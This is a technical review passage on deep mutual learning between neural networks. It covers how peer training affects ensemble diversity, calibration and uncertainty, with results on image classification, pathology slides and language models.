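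When predictions are close, the limit is typically about twice the disagreement. This is because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small differences, and the mean squared distance between pairs of points, counting each point's zero distance from itself, is twice their mean squared distance from the centre. When confident networks contradict each other, the limit is much too loose to be informative. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, their disagreement is 0.64 but the limit is 2.25, even though the disagreement between two networks can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

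The factor $(K-1)/K^2$ falls from 0.25 for two networks to 0.16 for five, but larger cohorts don't necessarily agree more. $L_{\text{DML}}$ is a sum over the peers, so it grows with the cohort if the typical divergence between two peers stays the same. With two networks, the limit is half the mean divergence between different peers, and with five it is 80%.

### What less disagreement means

Tchokponhoue and colleagues concluded that DML reduces the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. The mathematics supports this if epistemic uncertainty is defined as $J$, but it doesn't show that the networks have learned more about the images.

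Only the training data make independent networks agree, so their disagreement on a new input is a sign that the data don't determine the answer. DML also rewards agreement directly, so its networks can agree even when the data don't determine the answer. In the extreme case of five copies of one network, $J$ is zero on every input, including inputs that the network has no basis for classifying.

The two peers in the example could remove their disagreement in several ways, with very different effects on the total uncertainty:

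| Predictions | Mean entropy | Disagreement | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.588 | 0.034 | 0.623 |
| Both become (0.80, 0.14, 0.06) | 0.623 | 0 | 0.623 |
| Both become (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Both become (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.802 | 0 | 0.802 |

If the peers converge to their average, the combined prediction does not change, and the uncertainty that used to appear as disagreement now appears as mean entropy. In the other two cases, total uncertainty falls or rises by a large amount, and the bound does not determine which. Neither side of the bound includes the label, so the bound also cannot show whether any of these predictions is closer to the truth.

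The bound also applies to each input separately, but training directly reduces the mimicry losses only on the training data. Calculating the mimicry loss on a new input doesn't require its label, but it does require the networks' predictions, which are enough to calculate the disagreement directly. Disagreement can also be low because none of the networks has learned much, as was probably the case at the start of training in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

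Experiments with BatchEnsemble, in which networks share most of their weights but each has its own small set of multipliers, give some evidence that networks can agree closely and still be poorly calibrated. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained four-member versions on CIFAR-10 that differed in the starting values of these multipliers. With starting values close to 1, disagreement between members was only 0.012, and the averaged prediction had an error of 8.2% and an ECE of 5.5%. With random starting values of +1 and −1, disagreement was 0.106, the error was nearly the same at 8.1%, and the ECE was 2.2%. The first version also trained for longer, which may account for part of its overconfidence. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) similarly states that sharing parameters or not training members independently tends to reduce diversity, and with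 it accuracy and calibration. None of this evidence involves the DML loss, but it is a reason not to treat low disagreement as a sign of reliability.

### A test on pathology slides

Tchokponhoue and colleagues applied DML to an ensemble in DICE, a system that classifies microscope slides of tissue. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so they cut it into patches of 512 × 512 pixels. A pathology foundation model, a large network already trained on many such images, turns each patch into a list of features. A small network called a head then weights the patches, combines them and predicts a diagnosis for the slide.

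DICE uses five frozen foundation models from different developers, with between 307 million and 1.1 billion parameters. It trains only a separate head for each model, using the standard DML loss so that the heads learn from one another's predictions, and averages the five predictions at test time. Each head receives different features of the same slide, which gives the cohort a source of diversity that ordinary peers lack.

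The three datasets were PANDA, with 10,013 prostate biopsies in six grades of severity, and CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17, with 399 and about 950 lymph node slides with or without cancer that has spread from the breast. The researchers trained each system five times on different parts of the training data and tested it on a fixed set of slides. As a control for DML, they trained the five heads independently on the same foundation models and averaged their predictions. The full version of DICE adds another loss term that pulls the heads' internal representations of a slide closer together.

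The table gives the NLL multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Dataset | Independent heads, averaged | DML alone, averaged | DML with representation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 53.3 ± 1.2 | 54.6 ± 3.0 | 48.9 ± 1.7 |
| CAMELYON16 | 11.7 ± 2.6 | 12.2 ± 1.1 | 11.5 ± 0.9 |
| CAMELYON17 | 54.2 ± 8.7 | 50.5 ± 3.0 | 54.6 ± 3.0 |

DML alone was slightly worse than independent training on two datasets and better on the third, but all three differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The Brier scores (multiplied by 100) follow the same pattern, at 4.9 for independent heads and 5.0 for DML on PANDA, 2.6 and 2.9 on CAMELYON16, and 14.6 and 13.8 on CAMELYON17. The two versions also classified almost equally well, and their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, differed by at most 0.4 points on any dataset. This experiment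 therefore gives no clear evidence that DML improves an averaged prediction.

Averaging itself helped more consistently. The best single foundation model on each of the three datasets had NLLs of 58.0, 14.8 and 58.6, and averaging independent heads improved on all three. The NLL of an averaged prediction can never be higher than the mean NLL of its members. The same is true of the Brier score, but the LeNet results show that it is not true of ECE. Tchokponhoue and colleagues did not report ECE, so it is unclear how well calibrated these averages were.

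The extra alignment term lowered the NLL on PANDA from 54.6 to 48.9 and raised the F1 score from 73.6 to 76.6, but on CAMELYON17 it raised the NLL from 50.5 to 54.6 and lowered the F1 score from 79.3 to 77.2. Zhang and colleagues had found that aligning the features of peer networks removed nearly all the benefit of DML. Heads that use five different foundation models may be diverse enough to tolerate some alignment, but even then the result depended on the dataset.

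### Finding likely mistakes

A hospital could use an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which slides a pathologist should check. For this to work, the entropy of the averaged prediction should be higher on misclassified slides than on correctly classified ones. Tchokponhoue and colleagues used Cliff's delta to measure how well entropy separates the two groups. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified slide has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, minus the probability that it has lower entropy. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 if entropy is no better than chance.

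On PANDA, the full version of DICE scored 0.65, meaning that a misclassified slide had higher entropy than a correctly classified one about 82% of the time. On CAMELYON17, DML alone did best, scoring 0.40, which corresponds to about 70% of the time. The researchers left CAMELYON16 out of this test because most methods made too few errors on it.

They then trained the systems on CAMELYON16 and tested them on CAMELYON17, to see whether the uncertainty would still be useful on slides from a different collection. DML alone scored 0.66, again the best result. Both versions of DICE also did better than the other methods when trained on CAMELYON17 and tested on CAMELYON16.

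In a more practical test, the researchers used validation slides to choose an entropy threshold, rejected every test slide above it, and calculated the F1 score on the rest. On PANDA, the full version of DICE had the highest score after rejection. On CAMELYON17, rejecting uncertain slides improved the test score only for the two DICE versions, although the other methods' thresholds had worked on the validation slides.

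These results are useful for DICE as a whole, but they don't show that DML was responsible. The researchers compared DICE only with other methods designed to estimate uncertainty, and left out the independently trained heads on the same five foundation models. The deep ensemble in these tests used five heads on a single foundation model, so DICE could have done better because it combined five models that had learned from different images. Adding the independent heads to the comparison would separate the two explanations.

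The tests also used the total entropy of the averaged prediction, whereas the theorem concerns only the part due to disagreement between the heads. Tchokponhoue and colleagues do not report how large that part was or how much DML reduced it. If DML removed most of it, the entropy that identified mistakes must have come mainly from the uncertainty of the individual heads.

They warn in their conclusion that too much alignment may harm uncertainty estimates, while too little limits the benefit of combining the models. To address this, they introduced the representation term gradually, which also kept the heads from collapsing to trivial solutions. They describe the choice of alignment strength as an open problem. The DML term has no adjustable weight in their loss, so they did not test how uncertainty changes as the predictions agree more closely.

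### Deep ensembles compared with one DML network

People often use DML to get one good network and discard its peers, so the practical alternative to a deep ensemble may be a single DML network. *Improving Accuracy and Calibration via Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning* compares a deep ensemble, which averages three independently trained networks, with the main DML network alone. All figures are percentages.

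| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, ensemble of three | Accuracy, one DML network | ECE, ensemble of three | ECE, one DML network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 95.79 | 94.84 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 95.63 | 94.10 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet34 | 58.78 | 56.44 | 1.95 | 3.78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | 57.60 | 56.50 | 3.32 | 2.52 |

The ensemble was more accurate in all four cases, by 0.95 to 2.34 points. It also had a lower ECE in three of them, although the difference for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean anything. With ResNet50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the DML network was better calibrated. Averaging may have left that ensemble underconfident, in which case temperature scaling would correct it. Classwise ECE differed even less, by at most 0.0003, with the ensemble better in two cases and DML in the other two.

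The ensemble takes more computation than DML because it runs three networks on every test image instead of one. It also trains three full-sized networks, while DML probably trained one alongside a smaller ResNet18. When Liu and colleagues added a second peer, so that both methods trained three networks, the DML ResNet34 reached 57.46% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, and it was still less accurate and less well calibrated than the ensemble.

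How much the extra computation at test time matters depends on the application. In DICE, extracting features with five foundation models took about five times as long as with one, but the whole process took only 2.25 times as long (345 seconds per slide compared with 153). The overall increase was smaller because every version first has to find the tissue and cut out the patches. For a small classifier that has to answer immediately, three networks may be too many.

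Temperature scaling also needs only one network at test time, and it gave a ResNet34 on Tiny-ImageNet almost the same ECE as the three-network ensemble (1.92% compared with 1.95%). Compared with the temperature-scaled network, the ensemble was four points more accurate and the single DML network less than two.

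## Can the networks share information and still stay different?

Researchers have tried several ways to let networks learn from one another without becoming nearly identical. Differences between the networks are useful during training because each network can learn more from peers that differ from it. They are also useful after training, because averaging the predictions of equally accurate networks works better when their errors differ. A method can provide one of these benefits without the other, so results for a single network may not carry over to an average, or vice versa.

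### A separate target for each peer

In methods such as ONE, all the networks learn from the same combined target, which pulls them towards the same prediction. Chen and colleagues blamed this for the loss of diversity they measured in 2019, and gave each peer its own target. In their method, OKDDip, peer $a$'s target is a weighted average of all the peers' predictions, including its own:

$$t_a = \sum_b \alpha_{ab}\, p_b, \qquad \sum_b \alpha_{ab} = 1$$

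The weights come from an attention mechanism, which learns how much each input matters. Two learned matrices turn each peer's internal features $h$ into two lists of numbers, $L(h)$ and $E(h)$, and the weight $\alpha_{ab}$ is proportional to $\exp(L(h_a)^\top E(h_b))$. Because $L$ and $E$ differ, the weights need not be symmetric, so a weak peer can learn a lot from a strong one that gives it almost no weight.

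The two peers in the earlier example predict (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). With equal weights, both would have the target (0.80, 0.14, 0.06). If each gives its own prediction a weight of 0.7, the targets are (0.84, 0.12, 0.04) and (0.76, 0.16, 0.08), so the peers no longer move towards the same point.

A peer's weight on itself also weakens the mimicry loss. With the target held fixed and a temperature of 1, the derivative of this loss with respect to peer 1's logits is $p_1 - t_1 = \alpha_{12}(p_1 - p_2)$, so with a weight of 0.3 on the other peer, the pull towards that peer is 30% as strong as in DML. Chen and colleagues point out that the distillation loss is smallest when each peer's weight is entirely on itself, which amounts to independent training. In their formulas, the attention weights affect only this loss, so training tends to push the peers towards independence.

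OKDDip therefore adds another network, the group leader, which learns from the labels and the plain average of the peers' predictions. After training, the user keeps only the leader. With separate networks, the leader's error rate was 0.06 to 1.41 points lower than a DML peer's for all five architectures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 leader had an error rate of 25.42%, compared with 26.03% for DML.

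Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-32 branches that share their lower layers.

| Version | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Branches trained independently | 27.84 |
| One OKDDip peer, with no leader | 27.79 |
| Leader, with peers that learn only from labels and an entropy term | 26.71 |
| Leader, with peers that learn from their plain average | 26.35 |
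| Leader, with symmetric attention weights | 26.05 |
| Leader, full method | 25.63 |

An OKDDip peer was hardly better than an independently trained branch, so the peers gained almost nothing from one another. The leader, however, beat an independent branch by 2.21 points. Its advantage was 1.49 points when the peers learned from their plain average, and giving the peers separate targets added the other 0.72. Most of the gain therefore came from distilling an ensemble into one network, and a smaller part came from keeping the ensemble diverse.

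On CIFAR-10, an ensemble that averaged the peers beat one that averaged independently trained networks for all five architectures, by 0.09 to 0.40 points, whereas DML had made the ensemble worse for four of the five. OKDDip's error also kept falling as the number of branches rose from three to eight, while ONE's hardly changed.

Wu and Gong got weaker results when they tested OKDDip themselves. It beat DML in only five of twelve comparisons on the two CIFAR datasets. Their OKDDip setup used three branches with shared lower layers, which left only two peers besides the leader, while the DML networks were fully separate.

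### Different inputs and slower targets

Wu and Gong's method, peer collaborative learning (PCL), gives each branch a different random crop of the same picture, and each crop may also be mirrored. Training then pushes the branches toward matching predictions from different views of the object. Without this step, ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 rose by about half a percentage point.

Each branch learns from an ensemble teacher and from time-averaged versions of the other branches. After every step, the averaged weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the current weights, so they mainly reflect the last thousand or so steps. With Wu and Gong's batch size, that is about two and a half passes through the CIFAR training images. This loss does not reward the branches for being different.

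PCL had the lowest error of all tested methods for six architectures on both CIFAR datasets. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, its error was 20.02%, compared with 22.14% for DML. Wu and Gong also tracked the average distance between the branches' predictions. For the first 150 epochs, PCL's branches differed more than those of the competing methods. In the last 150 they differed less, yet their ensemble was still the most accurate. Wu and Gong attribute this to the averaged peers having become accurate, and therefore similar, by then. Diversity may matter more early in training, when the branches still have different things to learn, than at the end.

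Neither OKDDip nor PCL has published calibration results, so their gains in accuracy don't show whether either makes a network's confidence more reliable.

### Penalties on similarity

A more direct approach is to add a loss term that penalises networks for being alike. Pham and colleagues added two such terms for their Bayesian networks. Besides improving calibration, as described earlier, the terms raised the two peers' average accuracy by up to 0.95 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 points on CIFAR-10 compared with plain DML.

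*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) describes a penalty that encourages the networks in an ensemble to rely on different parts of a picture. The penalty is based on saliency maps, which show how much each part influences a network's prediction. The paper reports better calibration and accuracy than conventional ensembles on benchmarks including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These networks do not learn from one another's predictions, so the result does not show how the penalty would work with a mimicry loss.

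Penalties on similar features or saliency maps are compatible with DML, because one network can recognise a dog from its head and the other from its tail while both give the same probabilities. A penalty on similar predictions would work against the mimicry loss. If the penalty subtracts $c \, D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1)$ from peer 1's loss, the derivative becomes $(1-c)(p_1 - p_2)$, which is the same as DML with a smaller weight on the mimicry loss.

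### Different roles for two networks

In *Asymmetric Decision-Making in Online Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the DML loss to train a larger and a smaller network together, but gave them different additional tasks. They first compared the features of ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 at each position in an image. The features were similar mainly on the object rather than the background, but many of the differences were also on the object.

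Their method, ADM, uses the cosine similarity $S$ between the two networks' features at each position, which is 1 when the features point in the same direction. Each network classifies the picture a second time, from features weighted by

$$\text{smaller network: } \frac{1+S}{1+\bar S}, \qquad \text{larger network: } \frac{1-S}{1-\bar S}$$

where $\bar S$ is the average similarity over all positions. If the similarities at two positions are 0.8 and 0.2, the smaller network's weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and the larger network's are 0.4 and 1.6. An extra label loss on this second prediction trains the smaller network where the two agree and the larger one where they differ. Another loss pulls the smaller network's features towards those of the larger, but not the reverse, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues had found that imitating the smaller network made the larger one's features less diverse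 and harmed its performance.

On ImageNet, ADM raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.12% with plain DML to 71.59%. Its partner, a ResNet-34, improved from 73.78% to 73.93%, which only matched its accuracy when trained alone. The gains were larger when the two networks were of different types. A half-width MobileNetV2 gained 0.89 points on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 as its partner, and 1.41 points on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-16-2.

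One ablation supports the idea that a more distinct peer is a better source of targets. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues added only the larger network's extra loss to DML, the ResNet-34 reached 74.07%. The ResNet-18 also improved, from 71.12% to 71.46%, although this loss did not apply to it directly. That gain is only about a third of a point, averaged over three runs.

The claim that ADM gives better calibration than DML appears only in a figure caption, and the main text gives no ECE values. According to the same caption, ADM also brought the smaller network's predictions closer to the larger one's than DML did. ADM may therefore keep the larger network's features distinct while making the two networks' predictions more alike.

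### Differentiated deep mutual learning

*Improving Accuracy and Calibration via Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning* presents Diff-DML, a method that aims to improve calibration by preserving diversity between the networks. The method first appeared as the "mutual-transport ensemble" in the 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues, so the two papers count as one study.

The 2025 paper names two strategies, a differentiated training strategy and a diversity-preserving learning objective. These names seem to correspond to two differences that the preprint describes between the primary network, which the user keeps, and the auxiliary network, which the user discards. The primary's learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls in steps after the first 100 epochs, while the auxiliary's stays at 0.01 throughout. The two networks also have different losses. If $f$ is the primary's prediction and $g$ the auxiliary's,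 the losses are

$$L_f = -\log f(y) + a\, D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f), \qquad L_g = D_{KL}(f \,\|\, g)$$

The primary's loss is the same as in DML, with an adjustable weight $a$. The auxiliary has no label loss and learns only to match the primary. Liu and colleagues reasoned that cross-entropy against the labels makes networks overconfident, so an auxiliary trained without it should be less overconfident and help restrain the primary.

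In the earlier example, the primary predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the auxiliary (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with $a = 1$. In DML, the second network's derivative would be (−0.50, 0.32, 0.18), of which the label contributes (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10). Without the label loss, only (−0.20, 0.12, 0.08) remains. The auxiliary still becomes more confident as it follows the primary, but more slowly, so its targets are softer while it lags behind.

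These targets are soft only temporarily. If training could adjust every example's logits freely, the auxiliary network's derivative would be zero only when its prediction matched the primary's, and the primary network's derivative would be zero only when both predictions matched the label. Both networks would therefore approach complete certainty, as in DML.

The situation is different if the auxiliary cannot fully match the primary. Suppose training has settled, so that scaling either network's logits no longer lowers its loss. Ignoring weight decay, the condition used earlier for DML then gives these averages over the training data:

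$$H_g = H_f + D_{KL}(f \,\|\, g), \qquad H_f = L_{\text{label}} + a\left[D_{KL}(f \,\|\, g) + D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f)\right]$$

Here $H_f$ and $H_g$ are the two networks' average entropies, and $L_{\text{label}}$ is the primary's average label loss. The auxiliary is less certain than the primary by exactly the remaining divergence. In plain DML, the same disagreement adds only half as much to the peers' average entropy. Diff-DML can therefore soften the primary's predictions more than DML can, but these equations don't ensure that the softening matches the primary's accuracy on new images.

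### What the ensemble proposition proves

Liu and colleagues link their method to deep ensembles through a short proposition. Let $h = (1-\beta)f + \beta g$ be a weighted average of the two predictions. If $h$ and $g$ are held fixed while the primary's weights $\theta$ change, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} D_{KL}(h \,\|\, f) = \beta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f)$$

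Matching the average thus has the same effect as matching the auxiliary, but with a strength of only $\beta$.

The target $h$ has two parts, one from $f$ and one from the auxiliary. With $h$ fixed, only the term $-\sum_k h_k \log f_k$ in the divergence depends on $\theta$. In the gradient of this term, the part from $f$ contributes a multiple of $\sum_k f_k \, \partial \log f_k / \partial\theta = \sum_k \partial f_k / \partial\theta$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the auxiliary's part remains, multiplied by $\beta$.

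In the example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the average is (0.80, 0.14, 0.06). The derivative for the primary's logits is $f - h$ = (0.10, −0.06, −0.04), which is half of what it would be if the primary matched the auxiliary directly (0.20, −0.12, −0.08). In OKDDip, a peer's own weight reduces the derivative by the same rule.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method improves the primary network's calibration and the diversity of its predictions by continually aligning it with an ensemble. However, the proposition holds whatever loss trains $g$, so it also applies to plain DML and cannot explain why Diff-DML does better. It also doesn't show that the networks stay different, because moving $f$ towards $h$ also moves it towards $g$.

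### Results against plain DML

The table compares single networks trained with DML and Diff-DML. For each measure, the DML figure comes first.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Classwise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 94.84 → 95.39 | 1.26 → 0.68 | 0.00332 → 0.00243 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 94.10 → 95.20 | 1.06 → 0.90 | 0.00306 → 0.00260 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet34 | 56.44 → 57.50 | 3.78 → 1.33 | 0.00161 → 0.00152 |
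| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet50 | 56.50 → 58.02 | 2.52 → 1.20 | 0.00154 → 0.00148 |

Diff-DML improved all three measures in every case. The ECE reduction for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but the reductions on Tiny-ImageNet are substantial. Unlike plain DML, Diff-DML had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on Tiny-ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. It also had a lower classwise ECE than temperature scaling in all four cases, though only slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

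When CIFAR-100 is included, the single Diff-DML network was less accurate than an ensemble of three independent networks in five of six cases, but had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in five of six. The ensembles' averaged outputs were not temperature-scaled, and scaling them might have reduced their ECEs.

The preprint also reports AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 91.80% for training on labels alone, 94.08% for the ensemble of three and 94.87% for the new method. On CIFAR-100, it was 86.93%, 88.19% and 88.38%, respectively. These gains are useful because softening every prediction by the same temperature may do little to change which predictions are most confident.

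### Corrupted images and new domains

Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR networks on images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. With one auxiliary network, their method was about as well calibrated as the best existing methods. With two, it had a lower ECE than the others across the levels of severity.

They also used PACS, a dataset of art, sketches, cartoons and photographs, to test how well the methods work when the domain changes. The new method was the only one that was both more accurate and better calibrated than training on labels alone in all four domains. On sketches, it raised accuracy from 52.45% to 64.55% and lowered ECE from 23.08% to 3.62%. On art, ECE fell from 30.80% but was still 13.70%. In every domain, at least one other method had a lower ECE than the version with one auxiliary, though no method was best calibrated in all four.

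None of the tests on corrupted images, new domains or likely mistakes included plain DML. The tests therefore show that the complete method still performs well when the data change, but not that its modifications to DML are the reason.

### Sensitivity to the weight and the auxiliary network

On CIFAR-100, classwise ECE varied by less than 0.0002 across mimicry weights, but ordinary ECE rose above 2% at the extreme weights. Liu and colleagues still describe their method as robust to the choice of weight. Focal loss had an ECE of 1.55% for the same architecture, so a badly chosen weight would cancel the method's advantage in calibration.

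The choice of auxiliary network matters even more. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet34 or ResNet50 trained with each auxiliary.

| Auxiliary network | CIFAR-10: ResNet34 / ResNet50 | CIFAR-100: ResNet34 / ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 8.00 / 7.65 | 5.31 / 7.67 |
| ResNet18 | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.86 |
| ResNet34 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 1.17 / 0.91 |
| ResNet50 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.85 |

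The entropy equations may explain the underconfidence noted earlier with the two-layer network. That network probably could not match the primary closely, so a large divergence remained. Liu and colleagues advise against using an auxiliary much less accurate than the primary, and acknowledge that this restriction makes the method harder to apply to very large models.

### Does diversity explain the gain?

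The 2025 abstract says that plain DML loses diversity that is crucial for calibration, and that Diff-DML preserves it. The preprint does not measure how different the two networks' predictions are. It also compares DML only with the complete method, which changes both the auxiliary's loss and its learning rate. The result tables in the 2025 supplement likewise compare complete methods. Separating the effects of the two changes would take four versions of the experiment, with and without the auxiliary's label loss, each with a constant and a falling learning rate.

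Diversity may not be the main cause. The auxiliary is trained only to match the primary, so its loss would be lowest if the two networks made identical predictions. A different architecture also seems unnecessary, since a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 was equally well calibrated whether its auxiliary was another ResNet34 or a ResNet18. The two-layer network, the auxiliary least similar in design to the primary, gave by far the worst results.

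Softer targets are a simpler explanation for the lower ECE. An auxiliary without a label loss lags behind the primary, and its learning rate could increase the lag. Early in training, the auxiliary follows slowly because its learning rate is a tenth of the primary's. Later, if each step of the schedule cuts the primary's rate by a factor of ten, as is common, the auxiliary's rate becomes higher. The auxiliary may then keep fluctuating instead of settling, so its predictions would not match the primary's exactly.

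Softness alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy also rose by 0.55 to 1.52 points compared with DML. The auxiliary may provide better secondary probabilities or stronger regularisation, and diversity could still contribute. Measuring the distance between the networks' predictions during training and applying temperature scaling to the DML networks would help show how much each factor matters.

### The case against forcing diversity

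*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe et al., 2023), a study of nearly 600 ensembles, found that encouraging different predictions often harms ensembles of large networks, though it helps ensembles of small ones. Discouraging diversity was often harmless for the large networks. Even when methods increased diversity without making the individual networks worse, using them meant giving up other possible gains. The study suggests building ensembles from more powerful networks, even if they are less diverse.

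The squared-error equation from earlier helps explain why diversity can fail to improve an ensemble. If two networks both give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.95, a diversity loss might move one to 1.00 and the other to 0.90. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.005, but the networks' mean squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.005 to 0.010. Their average prediction is still 0.95, so the ensemble's error is unchanged. Large networks are already right on most examples, so there are few errors for more diverse predictions to correct.

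*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares et al., 2023) examines a related problem in networks trained together to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction. These ensembles generally do worse than independently trained ones, even though joint training directly optimises the prediction that people will use. According to the paper, this is because joint training can make networks that have learned much the same thing look more diverse than they are. The shift from 0.95 to 1.00 and 0.90 shows how this could happen, since the average stays at 0.95.

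Plain DML should not have this problem, because it does not train the average and its mimicry loss penalises such shifts. A method that also rewards different predictions could reintroduce the problem. Penalties on features or saliency maps are less direct, but they could still make a network rely on worse evidence because its peer already uses the best.

These objections mainly apply to ensembles whose predictions will be averaged. They apply less directly when the user keeps only one network, though diversity might still give that network better targets during training. Even an averaged ensemble may do best with less diversity than independent networks have. On CIFAR-100, OKDDip's branches were less diverse than independently trained branches, but their average had a lower error for all three architectures compared (19.54% against 20.18% for ResNet-110). Chen and colleagues concluded that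 diversity alone does not make a good ensemble. Agreement may also do less harm when the networks start with different information. In DICE, for example, extra alignment between heads on five foundation models improved the results on prostate biopsies.

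## Does mutual learning carry over to language models?

Several studies have found that language models trained together beat models trained alone, mainly when the peers see different data or start with different strengths. Peers that learn from the same data in the same way gain little.

### What changes when the classes are tokens

A language model is a classifier that runs once for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the label is the next token in the text, so the DML loss needs no change.

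However, language models choose among far more classes. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing a fixed teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models. Peers change throughout training, so stored predictions would go out of date, and both models have to keep running. When Anshumann and colleagues ran a teacher with 3 billion parameters alongside a student with 300 million, the student trained at about a third of its normal speed. Peers of equal size that train on the same text require less extra computation, because each already computes the predictions the other needs.

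Training the student on only the teacher's most likely tokens is a shortcut that makes the student overconfident. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.2 among all the others. A student that learns only from those three scales them up to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 and gives the others zero. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments, students had an ECE of 10.6% when they learned from the top three tokens, 2.2% with the top 50 and 0.7% with the full distribution. Pooling all tokens outside the top 50 into one extra class lowered the ECE to 0.4%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* also found that students trained only on the teacher's single most likely token were poorly calibrated against the data.

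Two models may also divide text into different tokens, so their classes don't match. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) notes that the usual token-level losses require a shared vocabulary. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, align the models word by word. If one model splits a word into two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.2 and −1.0, the total is −1.2, and a peer that splits the word into three tokens receives −0.4 for each. This preserves the probability of the word in the text but carries no information about the alternatives, from which DML peers mainly learn. *DrugReason* (2026), a system for finding new uses for existing drugs, avoids the problem by having a Llama and a Qwen model match each other only on the probabilities of the answer labels.

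Language models also often train on text they have written, because in use they have to continue from their own earlier words, including their mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token in it. In mutual learning, the two peers write different answers, so each has to process the other's text as well as its own. Model-written text has no correct next token to use as a label. Often the only outside check is whether the final answer is right, which constrains the models much less than a label for every prediction would.

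### Codistillation on web text

Anil and colleagues tested codistillation on a language model in 2018. They used a recurrent network with two layers of 1,024 units and a vocabulary of 24,006 word pieces. The training text, taken from web pages, contained 673 billion tokens, but even the runs on 256 GPUs used only 2.3% of it.

Codistillation took half as many steps as ordinary training, and also fewer than distilling in two stages. Anil and colleagues trained two networks for 18,000 steps and then distilled their average into a third for 9,000, reaching a cross-entropy of 4.0 after 27,000 steps in total. A codistilled pair reached about the same value after 10,000. Anil and colleagues expected little difference in final quality between codistillation and well-tuned offline distillation. Most of the gain over ordinary training disappeared when both codistilled networks saw the same text.

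### Peers that match token probabilities

*Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found the same dependence on different data in modern models. Li, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained model on mathematics, medicine, law and general instructions. The copies first trained separately on the correct text. Each then also learned from the KL divergence between its token probabilities and its peer's. This is close to standard DML, except that both peers start from the same pretrained weights, so random initialization cannot make them differ.

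The difference came from how often each copy trained on each subject. One copy sampled subjects in proportion to how much data each had, while the other sampled small subjects more often, which raised medicine's share from about 5% to 17%. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

| Training | Scores of the two models |
|---|---|
| Alone, one with each kind of sampling | 22.83 and 22.97 |
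| Peers, both with proportional sampling | 22.50 and 22.45 |
| Peers, both with smoothed sampling | 23.18 and 22.22 |
| Peers, one with each kind, fixed mimicry weight | 24.07 and 23.92 |
| Peers, one with each kind, adaptive weights | 25.03 and 24.54 |

When peers used the same sampling, three of the four scored lower than a model trained alone. In three repeated runs of the methods with different sampling, the standard deviation was between 0.06 and 0.38, so these lower scores could be due to chance. The gains of about one point with different sampling and a fixed weight are more convincing.

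The adaptive version sets a separate mimicry weight for each subject and each direction of transfer. Every 1,000 steps, it tries lowering, keeping and raising the weights in short trial runs, then applies the change that gave the learning model the best validation score. Across Llama-3.2-1B and two other models, the adaptive version raised scores by 1.57 to 2.54 points compared with training each model alone. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since single Llama-3.2-1B models trained for twice as long reached only 23.05 and 22.94.

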